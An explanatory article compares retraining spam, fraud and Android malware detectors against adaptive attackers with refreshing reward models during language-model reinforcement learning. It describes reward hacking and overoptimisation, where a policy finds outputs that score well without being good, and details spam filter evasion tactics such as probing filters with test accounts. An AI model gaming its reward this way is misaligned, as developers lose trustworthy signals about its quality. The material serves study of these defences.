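# Retraining spam, fraud and malware detectors against adaptive attackers, and what it implies for refreshing rewards in AI training

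## What do retraining a detector and refreshing a reward have in common?

Spam filters, card-fraud models and malware detectors are classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled past examples to sort incoming items into malicious and legitimate ones. They become less accurate in use, partly because spammers, fraudsters and malware authors change tactics to evade detection, so companies keep retraining them.

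Developers of large language models face a problem that looks similar. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind that scored well. With enough training, it tends to find outputs that score well without being good. Some developers have begun to update the scoring during training, much as a security team retrains a filter. Security researchers have published on retraining detectors for more than twenty years, and how much of their experience applies to AI training depends on how closely the two situations match.

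### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a trained classifier that separates malicious items from legitimate ones. Usually it computes a score for each item and blocks the item when the score passes a threshold. Naive Bayes, long the standard method in spam filtering, builds the score out of the words in a message:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

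Here x is the message and xᵢ is one of its features, such as whether it contains a particular word. A word that appears mostly in spam raises the score, and one that appears mostly in ordinary mail lowers it.

A false negative is a malicious item that the detector lets through, and a false positive is a legitimate item that it blocks. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Fawcett argued in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a missed spam causes slight irritation, while a legitimate message deleted without trace can do serious harm. He therefore rejected plain accuracy as a measure. The public test set Ling-Spam holds 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams, so even a filter that blocked nothing would be 83% accurate on it.

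Moving a detector's threshold trades one error for the other, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. The organisers of the 2003 Data Mining Cup, a filtering contest, capped the false positive rate at 1%, though Fawcett noted that they didn't justify the number.

### Drift, with and without an attacker

Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and labels, that makes a trained model less accurate. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, splits the joint probability of inputs X and labels y into two factors:

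P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

P(X) describes which inputs arrive and how often, and P(y | X) is the chance that an input with given features is malicious. If mortgage offers double in a month but are spam as often as before, only P(X) has changed, and the ideal boundary between spam and legitimate mail stays where it was. P(y | X) changed for messages containing the word "nigeria", which according to Fawcett was not a strong predictor of spam until a money-transfer scam became popular. The boundary then had to move because the same word made a message more likely to be spam.

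In practice the distinction is less clean. A change in P(X) alone can still hurt a real detector, by sending it items of a kind it rarely saw in training. A change in P(y | X) doesn't lead to a predictable loss either. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes that connection as vague and heavily dependent on the type of model. A change in P(y | X) is awkward because it can arrive without warning, in which case only fresh labels reveal it. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which deals with attacks on computer networks and uses "concept drift" only for this kind of change, points out that the inputs may look the same while the old boundary has become wrong.

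Much drift would happen even if no attacker tried to evade the filter. Fawcett combined the weekly spam in one archive for 2002 with his own saved mail and estimated that spam's share of the mail varied between about 67% and 99%. In April 2003 a spam campaign for playing cards depicting "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes and soon abated, and the words typical of it lost most of their predictive value. Fawcett listed separately the drift that spammers cause by disguising messages to defeat filters. The two kinds of drift mix in practice. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, attributes departures from the training data to both changing legitimate behaviour and adaptive attacks, and adds that an attacker may exploit drift already under way.

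Unlike ordinary drift, drift caused by an attacker depends on the detector. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that deploying a classifier changes the data in ways that make it ineffective. They argued that methods designed for concept drift could not solve this, because those methods allow for changes over time but not for changes that depend on the classifier.

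They modelled the observation as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer can change a message x into x′ at a cost W(x, x′), and gains ΔU when a spam message that the filter would have blocked gets through. He looks for the lowest-cost change that brings the score below the threshold, and makes it only if the cost is less than ΔU. Some changes have too high a cost because they ruin the message, such as altering an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything.

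In the simplest experiment, the spammer could only add words. Each added word took 1 point from the spammer's score and each delivered spam added 20, which allowed up to 20 added words. On Ling-Spam, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spams before the attack and all 481 after it, with the same 2 false positives both times. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for the attack. For each message, it summed the probabilities of all the spams that the spammer would have disguised as that message. It missed 93 spams and had no false positives. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the new one missed 164.

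These figures overstate how well both sides would do in practice, since each player knew the other's costs and the spammer knew the filter completely. Dalvi and colleagues also imitated drift without an attacker by training the filters on Ling-Spam and running them on a different collection of 1,431 emails. The filters did only marginally worse there than filters trained on that collection, so the change of mailbox hurt them far less than a spammer's few well-chosen words.

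They also ran the game for many rounds of attack and retraining, and it never settled. The spammer added words that looked innocent, the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent, the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again. The filter's performance swung between two values. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, later gave a general theory of predictions that change the data they are about. They write D(θ) for the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and retraining is the routine response to this change in the data.

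### Policies, reward sources and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and whatever scores its outputs is the reward source. The reward source can be human raters, a reward model, an AI judge, or a program such as a set of unit tests for code. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat all the automatic scorers as proxies, simplified stand-ins for what developers want but cannot measure directly.

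A reward model is itself a trained model. People compare two answers, a and b, to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number r such that the numbers predict the choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If two responses have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one leads by 2 points, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, training fixes only the differences between scores, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

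The policy then trains to raise its expected reward, usually minus a penalty for straying:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the policy's answer, and KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from its starting model's. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack as an output that the proxy reward scores above one threshold and the gold reward scores below another. The gold reward is a stronger scorer hidden from the policy. In the paper's coding tasks, a weak set of tests supplies the proxy and a better set supplies the gold reward. A hack corresponds to a detector's false negative, a bad item that passes. The gold reward is rarely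 fully accurate either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the unanimous verdicts of three AI judges from different developers, and treated them only as a stronger reference.

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a rising proxy reward still brings better true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller proxies on its judgements, optimised policies against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the curve

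gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β now stand for constants that depend on the proxy. The peak lies where log d equals α/β − 1. Beyond it the proxy score can go on climbing while the outputs get worse.

### The comparison

Refreshing a reward means retraining, patching or replacing the reward source while the policy is in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical recipe in which developers generate outputs from the current policy every 2,000 steps, label them and add them to the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues describe a wider cycle in which developers retrain reward models, strengthen judges, add adversarial examples and then optimise the policy again. Each part of this process corresponds to part of a security team's work, as follows.

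| Security | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Spammer, fraudster or malware author | Policy |
| Spam filter or other detector | Reward source |
| Evasion: altering a malicious item so that it passes | Reward hacking: a poor output with a high score |
| Retraining the detector | Refreshing the reward |
| User reports, or chargebacks (card payments reversed after a dispute) | Judgements by raters |

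The table's matching of roles is a hypothesis. If it holds, update methods that kept detectors useful should also keep rewards useful, and those that failed in security should also fail in AI training. Some researchers already work as if the roles matched. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) pits a "Hacker" policy against an "Auditor", and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to find bad answers that a reward model overrates.

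The row that pairs the spammer with the policy is the easiest to doubt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a researcher's blog post, says the policy can be seen as an adversary of the reward model, but stresses that the policy is only maximising the reward its developers gave it. Gao and colleagues likewise attributed the fall in their gold scores mainly to outputs drifting beyond the proxy's training data, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose.

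The condition that Dalvi and colleagues set out is that the change in the data depends on the classifier, whether or not anything intends it. A policy in training meets this condition because it moves towards whatever its particular reward source overrates. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a forum essay, similarly argues that when one model supervises another in training, exploiting the supervisor is part of the training objective, and the "adversary" may simply be the optimisation algorithm. This makes the comparison worth testing, though a policy differs from a criminal in other ways that could still make it invalid.

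### What it means to keep pace

A defence keeps pace with attackers if it continues to do well on three measures: how many new attacks it detects at a fixed false positive rate, how much harm reaches users, and how many resources attackers need to evade it.

Detection has to be measured on new attacks, because any retrained detector does well on the examples it has just learned from. It also has to be measured at a fixed false positive rate, because a defender can always catch more by blocking more. Before any attack, the naive Bayes filter of Dalvi and colleagues missed 94 spams when they set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10, and 165 of the same set of spams when they set it at 1,000.

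Harm depends on volume as well as the detection rate. The archive Fawcett used received 146 spam messages a week in 2002, give or take 55. A filter that caught a steady 95% would have let through about 5 in a quiet week and 10 in a busy one. Harm can rise even when the filter improves. If detection rises from 90% to 95% while spammers triple their mailings, the number of messages that get through goes up by half. In fraud, the number of missed transfers is a poor measure of harm, since one large transfer can do more harm than a thousand small ones.

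Retraining can raise an attacker's costs without changing the detection rate. Suppose a spammer earns 20 units for each spam delivered, and each word he adds to disguise it costs him one unit. If retraining forces him to add 19 words instead of 2, the detection rate on his mail stays at zero, but his profit per spam falls from 18 units to 1. At 21 words he stops. The detection rate can also rise while the attacker's costs barely change. A filter that learns last month's trick perfectly will have a high detection rate for a few days, but if the next trick takes only one more word, the attacker loses almost nothing.

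For a refreshed reward, detection means the share of new hacks that the reward source now scores low, provided it marks down no more good outputs than before. Harm is the bad behaviour left in the model that people end up using. The attacker's effort is the amount of further training the policy needs to find its next hack. KL divergence can measure this effort only when comparing runs that use the same method, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers.

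## How did spammers respond when filters were updated?

Microsoft began research on trained spam filters around 1997. To train the first filter it shipped, 20 users collected their mail and labelled it by hand. The filter then ran for many months without an update. Spam hardly changed in that time, and words such as "sex", "free" and "money" remained good indicators. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add.

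By 2007 Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received as spam or good mail. Engineers could train a new filter from scratch in about an hour, even on more than a million messages. They had also moved from naive Bayes to methods such as logistic regression, which adjusts the weights of all the words together to fit the labelled mail. These methods could halve the spam that got through.

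Spammers also became faster at responding. Some of Hotmail's new techniques worked well on a broad range of old mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment.

### Disguised words

Most filters scored a message word by word, so spammers broke up the most incriminating words. Fawcett collected examples such as "v.ia.g.ra" and "Mo|ney", which most people can read but a simple word filter doesn't recognise. Some filters then removed the stray punctuation before scanning the message, and also counted it as further evidence of spam.

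Spammers could disguise words using HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails. They could replace a letter of "free" with its numeric code, or split the word with an invisible comment, and the reader's screen would still show "free". Mail servers handled too many messages to process complex HTML in full, so their filters missed the word.

In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used character encoding, which replaces letters with numeric codes. It was easy to detect because legitimate mail almost never encodes an ordinary letter such as "e". After Hotmail and others began to detect it, spammers gave it up, and its share fell to 0% by 2004. Token-breaking, which splits a word with comments or other tags, rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. Spammers can split a word in many ways, some of them hard to detect, so a filter that recognises one variant may miss the rest.

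One or both tricks appeared in at most 12% of Hotmail's spam in 2003 and in at least 15% in 2004. Spammers hid words in HTML more often in 2004, even though filters had eliminated one way of doing it. These figures are shares of the spam sent, so they don't measure how much of it reached inboxes.

### Image spam

Many mail providers combined a trained filter with similarity matching, which compares each new message with known spam. Some of the known spam comes from trap accounts, which should never receive legitimate mail. If a spammer finds a message that gets past the trained filter, matching stops him from sending identical copies to millions of people. To get past both defences, he also has to make every copy different.

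Image spam did this by moving the advertisement into a picture. The exchange that followed went through several rounds:

1. Spammers put a picture of their text in the message and surrounded it with random, innocent words. The randomness defeated matching, and the innocent words defeated the trained filter. Software that reads text in pictures was too slow for mail servers, and probably not accurate enough against people trying to fool it.
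2. At first the pictures mostly sat on websites and the messages only linked to them. Since most recipients never opened the message, this saved the spammers bandwidth. Many providers responded by blocking most pictures loaded from the web.
3. Spammers then embedded the pictures in the messages themselves. They used the same picture in millions of copies, and filter companies began matching the pictures.
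4. Spammers randomised the pictures. Some cut them into pieces that came together only when the recipient's mail program displayed the message.

In 2007 these randomised pictures were still especially difficult to identify automatically. Retraining on new labels could do little about them as long as the filter looked only at words, because the advertisement was in the picture and the message's text was innocent. Defenders had to build something that examined pictures. Embedding a picture in every message raised the spammers' costs a little, since it used up the bandwidth that linking had saved.

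### Test accounts and innocuous words

Anyone, including a spammer, can open an account at a large webmail service. Before a mailing, some spammers repeatedly sent test messages to their own Hotmail accounts until they understood how to beat the filter. Some also watched these accounts during the mailing and changed the message if copies stopped arriving.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much such probing helps a spammer who pads his messages with innocuous words. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled, and set both to a false positive rate of 10%. That rate is high, but they attributed part of it to mistaken labels. They then calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

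Without test accounts, a spammer has to guess which words to add to get past the filter. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Adding words common in ordinary English worked, but it usually took around a thousand or more words. The best guesses were words that appear often in news articles or online discussions but rarely in spam.

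With a test account, the spammer can find good words systematically. He starts with a message that the filter passes and changes it, one word at a time, towards one that it blocks, until the filter blocks it too. The last two versions are nearly identical, but one is just below the threshold and the other is just above it. He then adds words from a dictionary to the barely blocked version, testing them one at a time, and any word that gets it through is a good one. With many more tests, he can also rank the good words by checking which of them outweigh a given "bad" word.

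| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no tests | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Best good words found | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

Logistic regression was the better filter before the attack, with 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes. It was also easier to beat by probing, because it gave some words very large weights. Lowd and Meek considered adding noise to the filter's answers, but a spammer can average out the noise by repeating a test.

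Suppose a filter adds up word weights and blocks any message that scores 2.0 or more. "Free" weighs 2.0, "prize" weighs 1.5, and the innocuous words "agenda" and "minutes" weigh −1.0 each. A spam message containing "free" and "prize" scores 3.5. The spammer adds both innocuous words, the score drops to 1.5, and the message gets through. After enough spam of this kind, retraining moves the weights of "agenda" and "minutes" to 0.

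| Message | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Spam: "free", "prize" | 3.5, blocked | 3.5, blocked |
| Spam: "free", "prize", "agenda", "minutes" | 1.5, passed | 3.5, blocked |
| Genuine: "free", "agenda" | 1.0, passed | 2.0, blocked |

The retrained filter catches the disguised spam, but it also blocks a colleague's message asking whether you are free to discuss the agenda. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would let that message through, along with any spam whose only suspicious word is "free". *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), an article in Virus Bulletin, describes tests in which spam padded with common words made a retrained filter block more good mail.

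A real filter uses far more words, and retraining can often find weights that catch the disguised spam without this damage. Lowd and Meek tested this by disguising spam with words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 found by probing. They added words to each message until it got through or they reached 100 words. With the quicker probing method, the attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by 99.8% for logistic regression. After retraining on disguised examples, both filters blocked about as much of the disguised spam as they had blocked before any attack. The largest shortfall among the four combinations of filter and word list was 0.15%.

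The test favoured the defender. When retraining the filter, Lowd and Meek gave the disguised examples extra weight, and chose the weight that worked best on the test messages. Their spammer also kept using the same word list after the filter had learned it, whereas a real spammer would look for another. They called the experiments preliminary, and wrote that they assumed, "and hope!", that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists.

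Whether a new list is worth the test messages needed to build it depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. The quicker method of probing needs only 3,000 to 4,000 tests, so starting again after each retraining would have been a small effort for a spammer attacking a service as large as Hotmail. On a small mail system, the same number of tests could use up most of the profit.

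### Rotation or progress

Spam was clearly changing during this period, because filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old. But in the spam track of TREC, a US-government-supported series of evaluations, organisers ran old and new kinds of filter on old and new mail and found no material difference related to the mail's age. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because years of evasion should have made newer spam harder to catch.

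If spammers were only rotating between tricks, a filter that had gone a few weeks without retraining would fail because it was trained on last month's trick. A freshly trained filter would do as well as ever, because this month's trick is different but no harder to catch. If spammers' tricks were improving, each generation of spam would be harder to catch than the last, even for a filter trained on fresh labels.

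The design of the TREC tests may partly explain the puzzle. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes the standard method, in which the filter classified messages in chronological order and received the correct label immediately after each one. An old learning method could therefore learn a new trick within a few messages. The mail was also recorded in advance, so the spammers couldn't react to the filter being tested. The results show that newer spam was no harder to learn when labels arrived immediately, but those conditions are more favourable than any mail provider has.

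A few weeks without retraining also didn't hurt every filter so badly. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained filters on progressively older mail from two people's mailboxes. They measured error as the probability that a filter gives a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message. In one mailbox, this error rose from 0.02% with the most recent month of training mail to between 0.1% and 0.2% with mail six or seven months old. In the other, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over about ten months, which was well within the margin of error.

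Spammers changed the text of their messages much faster than the headers, the technical lines that record how a message was created and sent. When the filter used only the text, its error in the second mailbox grew about fivefold. Hotmail may also have faced faster change than these two people did, since spammers targeted it specifically.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues studied a longer record in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, a paper for the 2010 Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS). They ran 2.2 million messages, collected by spam traps between 1998 and 2010, through each of six releases of SpamAssassin, a free filter, dating from 2002 to 2009. SpamAssassin scores each message with hundreds of rules, of which they used only those about the message's content. The 2003 release had dropped 347 of the 655 rules from 2002 and added 283 new ones.

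For every release except the last, which was too recent to judge, the new rules matched less and less spam after the release date, and in some cases the drop was steep. The January 2007 release, the best of the six, recognised more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Most individual tricks became rarer once a rule detected them. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and a type of invalid message identifier fell from 23% to 1%. A minority became more common, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% to 5%.

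Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers notice when filters detect their tactics and drop them. The timing supports this, but not conclusively. People write rules for spam they have already seen, so each filter release would fit the spam of its own time best even if spammers ignored it. HTML disguises were already declining at the end of 2003, months before SpamAssassin's rules against them appeared in 2004, so SpamAssassin can't have started the decline. Other filters may have driven it, as the Hotmail figures suggest.

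Guerra and colleagues grouped spam messages by which SpamAssassin releases caught them. The largest group, 41% of the messages, was probably old-fashioned spam that mentioned products like Viagra openly. The 2002 release caught 57% of it, and the two newest caught at least 97%. Another 36% belonged to a kind that became dominant around 2004. The 2004 release caught 2% of it, the 2005 release 22%, and the 2007 release practically all of it. So for about three years, the most common kind of spam mostly got past SpamAssassin's content rules, although the complete filter also had other defences, such as lists of known spam sources.

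This is evidence of progress, since a new kind of spam appeared that older rules could not recognise. However, spammers kept sending it after the 2007 release caught it, and it still made up almost half of all spam in 2010. Guerra and colleagues explained that there are many spammers, and some use old mailing software or don't know the newer tricks. They also found signs of rotation. The share of spam that the 2007 release recognised best was growing again in 2010, possibly because spammers had noticed that the 2009 release was worse at detecting some old tricks. That release had dropped 253 rules and added only 92. One group of messages, most common before 2002, was also becoming slightly more frequent, and the 2007 release caught a third of it while the 2009 release caught none.

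Guerra and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Sullivan (2004), which found much less change. He reduced SpamAssassin's verdicts on 2,500 spam messages to two underlying dimensions. The dimension that stayed constant over time captured 70% of the information, and the one that changed captured 16%. Sullivan concluded that the volatility of spam was a myth.

Spammers seem to have mostly rotated their tricks rather than steadily improved them, but they were also working harder. At the 2004 CEAS conference, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two samples of Hotmail spam collected about a year apart. According to notes on his talk published by Apache (2004), the foundation behind SpamAssassin, the average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 to 1.73. Hardly any spammers added links to respectable websites in 2003, but 10% of the 2004 sample had them. Filter updates had apparently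 made spamming more work, though not enough to make spammers stop.

### Spam written by language models

Large language models make one of these tricks much easier. A spammer who wants to get past similarity matching needs many versions of the same message, and a model can write them in seconds. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) looked for model-written text in hundreds of thousands of malicious emails from Barracuda Networks, a security company that took part in the research. Because nobody can know for certain whether a model wrote a given email, they calibrated three detection methods on emails they had generated themselves and on mail from before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, almost none of which can have come from a model.

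By April 2025, language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in a sample of emails that Barracuda had detected, according to a conservative estimate. The figure was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or business partner. Attackers used the models to polish their language and to produce several versions of one message. Because the sample included only emails that Barracuda had already caught, the figures show that spammers have adopted language models, but not that the models help them evade filters.

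Fraudulent text messages are just as varied. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scams that people posted on Reddit, found that more than 95% of them resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. Scams that try to draw the recipient into a conversation became much more common between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely available. The researchers couldn't tell which messages a language model had written, so the timing may be a coincidence.

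The few measurements of how well current filters work disagree. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) cites a detection rate of 99.9% for Google's filters, which means one spam message in a thousand gets through. Researchers at Teesside University used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write 63 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other information. They sent the emails to accounts at three providers. Gmail let 86% through, Outlook 96% and Yahoo 10%.

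Yahoo's result is less impressive because it also marked 58–66% of the legitimate AI-written emails in the test as spam. Its filter may have been reacting to features that the spam and the legitimate emails shared. Gmail's two figures may differ because the 99.9% covers all spam, most of which may be crude and sent in enormous quantities, while a batch of 63 new emails gives a provider far fewer repeated copies and user complaints to go on. The Teesside test is therefore a poor guide to how a large campaign would fare, but a better guide to how a small, targeted attack would.

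Defenders can use language models as filters too. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 synthetic variants. Both models were good at detecting phishing without any training for the task, but they had trouble separating spam from legitimate mail, partly because people disagree about which emails are spam. For text messages, *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) found that language models worked best after further training on labelled spam. They also performed well as spam changed over time, so they might need retraining less often than older filters.

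Language models may help spammers more by increasing the harm from each delivered message than by getting more messages past filters. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,700 people. For some of them, a model searched the web for personal information and used it to write a tailored message. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, at very little cost. Generic messages did about equally well whether people or models wrote them, so the advantage came from personalisation. In a smaller experiment with 101 people, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) found that 54% clicked on links in fully automated messages, the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. If each delivered message gets three times as many clicks, a filter that used to catch 95% of phishing has to catch more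 than 98% to keep the number of victims from rising.

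## How fast do malware detectors go out of date, and which retraining schedules keep up?

Researchers often use Android apps to measure how malware detectors age, because AndroZoo, a public archive, holds millions of dated apps. Many of these detectors unpack an app without running it and turn it into a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for the phone's location, uses a particular Android function or contains a certain web address. Training finds combinations of features that are more common in malware than in legitimate apps. Malware programs with similar behaviour are grouped into families. A detector trained on a few members of a family will probably recognise the others, but a new family may not resemble anything it was trained on.

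These studies usually report an F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of blocked apps that really are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the detector blocks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that blocks 80% of malware, and makes one false alarm for every four correct blocks, scores 0.8.

### How mixed dates hid the decay

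By 2018, published F1 scores for Android malware detectors ran as high as 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that many of the tests behind such scores gave the detector information from the future. One common test, ten-fold cross-validation, shuffles all the apps, divides them into ten parts, and classifies each part with a detector trained on the other nine. If a malware family first appeared in 2016, the shuffle will almost always put some of its members in the training data, so the detector only has to recognise a family it was trained on. In real use, the detector has to classify the first members of a new family before anyone has labelled an example.

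To measure the effect, they ran two well-known detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Drebin uses yes-or-no features like those above, while MaMaDroid looks at which kinds of function in an app call which other kinds.

| Training and test apps | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
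| Malware and legitimate apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches how a company would use a detector, and both detectors did worst there. Testing on earlier apps is easier because old malware is often related to malware in the training data. When malware and legitimate apps come from different periods, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones. For instance, if all the malware in the collection is older than some Android function, any app that uses the function looks safe.

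Testing on an unrealistically high proportion of malware can also hide a detector's decay. Estimates of malware's share of Android apps ranged from 6% to about 19%, but the highest score reported for MaMaDroid came from a test with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, the time-ordered scores rose to 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid, but a program that labeled every app as malware would score 0.95 on the same test.

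### How fast accuracy falls

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on one year of apps and tested it on later apps. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. On APIGraph, a collection of about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, a detector they trained once and never updated missed an average of 38% of malware.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, put together a longer record, with just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 (they had no usable data for 2015). They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, and never updated them. All four declined in much the same way. These are the results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees:

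| Apps tested | F1 | Malware missed | Legitimate apps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, held back from training | 0.97 | 2% | 3% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 2% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1% |

Most of the loss came in the first few years. The same was true on APIGraph, where a LightGBM model trained on 2012 data missed 22% of malware in 2013, 48% in 2014 and an average of 45% from 2015 to 2018. So a detector can miss much more malware within two years and then hardly get worse.

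F1 makes the later decline on LAMDA look steeper than it was, because the score depends on how common malware is. According to the yearly counts in *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same group, malware made up 51% of the apps from 2013, less than 2% of those from 2024, and only 23 of the 44,663 from 2025. Suppose a detector always blocks 90% of malware and 2% of legitimate apps. Its F1 would still fall from 0.94 in 2013 to 0.58 in 2024 and 0.04 in 2025. The averages in the table also give each year equal weight, so the 23 malicious apps from 2025 count as much as the 46,355 from 2020.

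The share of malware missed, which doesn't depend on how common malware is, still rose from 2% to 64%. But it varied greatly from year to year, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular year.

### Retraining by the calendar or by an alarm

The simplest remedy is to retrain at fixed intervals. Some detectors go as far as updating after every newly labelled app, which takes more resources than retraining on a batch. Retraining only when a drift alarm goes off takes fewer. The alarm compares the features of new apps with those of slightly older ones, so it works without labels.

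Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, compared retraining schedules on five large families of Android malware. They sorted each family's apps by date and divided them into batches of 50, with the first 25 in each batch available for training and the other 25 used for testing. The classifier had to tell apps in one family from apps in another.

Their alarm sorts the apps from two neighbouring batches into clusters, so that similar apps are together, and measures how clear-cut the clusters are. For each app, a is the average distance to the other apps in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the apps in the nearest other cluster:

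silhouette coefficient = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The coefficient is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The program then moves forward by one batch and repeats the calculation. If the average coefficient changes by more than 0.05, the program raises an alarm and retrains the classifier.

Retraining at every batch meant training 423 models, while retraining only when the alarm went off meant training 256, or 39% fewer. Retraining on the alarm lowered accuracy by less than 1% on average. It saved the most retraining on the Boxer family, where the alarm went off at about half of the batches, and the least on Malap, which changed more often.

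Classifiers that were never retrained did much worse on average, but their accuracy sometimes rose again later. Mishra and Stamp thought malware authors had probably reused older variants, as spammers did with old tricks. Such reuse might also help explain why the miss rate on APIGraph stopped rising after two years.

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, extended this work to 400 experiments. They used the same five families, which make 20 pairs if each family takes a turn as the one that drifts. For each pair they trained four kinds of classifier, giving 80 combinations. They ran every combination five times: once without retraining, once with retraining at every batch, and once with each of three alarms:

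- The clustering alarm was similar to Mishra and Stamp's.
- The outlier alarm draws a boundary around most of the apps in one batch, and goes off if the ratio of apps outside to apps inside changes too much in a later batch.
- The third alarm is a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy, which estimates whether two batches could have come from the same distribution.

Retraining at every batch required 7,376 models in total. The results below are for a small neural network, with each alarm set to balance high accuracy against few retrainings.

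| When the classifier retrained | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| At every batch | 96.7% | None |
| Clustering alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
| Outlier alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| Statistical test | 93.8% | 69% |

The alarms kept most of the benefit of retraining while avoiding more than half of the work. But with the outlier alarm, the classifier got 5.1% of apps wrong, about one and a half times the 3.3% it got wrong when it was retrained at every batch.

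Neither study included legitimate apps, so the results show how well a classifier can keep telling two malware families apart, but not how many harmless apps it would block. Both studies also assumed that correct labels were available immediately. Berruz Chungata and colleagues had too few apps to set some aside for tuning, so they tuned their classifiers on the test apps and describe the results as an upper bound on performance.

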